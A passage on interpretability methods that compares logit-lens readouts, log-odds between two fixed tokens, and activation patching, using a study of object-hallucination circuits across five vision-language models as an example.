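Using the same lens for both conditions removes its bias only if the bias affects both equally. If one kind of prompt moves the hidden states into directions that W_U decodes poorly, the lens will show a difference that doesn't exist in the model. The size of an effect is also harder to compare than its sign, because the same change in the logits can move a probability from 0.50 to 0.73 in one model and from 0.98 to 0.99 in another.

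### Log-odds between two fixed tokens

Log-odds remove the influence of every other token in the vocabulary, which makes it easier to compare models with vocabularies of 50,000 and 150,000 tokens. They also show changes that probabilities hide. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* points out that logits can reveal a block suppressing an answer even when the answer's probability is already too close to zero to show the drop.

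Log-odds do not show whether either token is a plausible prediction. Probabilities of 0.36 and 0.24 give the same log-odds as 0.00036 and 0.00024. *Beyond Patching* therefore also reports the difference between the two probabilities, which is 0.12 for the first pair and 0.00012 for the second. At intermediate layers, log-odds still depend on the lens, and GPT-2's final bias adds a fixed amount that is absent from Llama's log-odds.

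### Interventions scored at the final layer

*Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* uses a stronger method, activation patching, to compare five models that take in images in different ways. It still lines up their layers by relative depth, which doesn't guarantee that layers at the same position perform the same function. But its main result comes from patching, which doesn't depend on a lens.

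The researchers added enough noise to the image tokens to reduce the models to guessing. They then restored one attention or MLP block to its original output and measured

effect = Δ_restored − Δ_noisy

where Δ is the logit of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one at the final layer. Dividing by the effect of restoring everything, Δ_clean − Δ_noisy, puts models with different logit scales on a common footing. In all five models, the blocks that mainly supported correct answers lay in the middle and later layers. Those more active when a model reported an object that wasn't there were concentrated in the early layers and near the two ends of the network.

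The researchers also scaled down the blocks linked to these errors, which reduced the errors by up to 76 per cent and lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points. Such a change in behaviour is better evidence of what the blocks do than a curve of their projected predictions.

However, restoring a group of blocks together had less effect than the sum of their individual effects. The combined effect was on average only 32 per cent of that sum, and individual cases ranged from 7 to 69 per cent. Several blocks apparently carried the same information. If one model spreads a computation over many such blocks and another concentrates it in a few, ranking single blocks can make the two models look more different than they are. An intervention also measures how much a block affects the final answer, but not what the model would have predicted at that layer.
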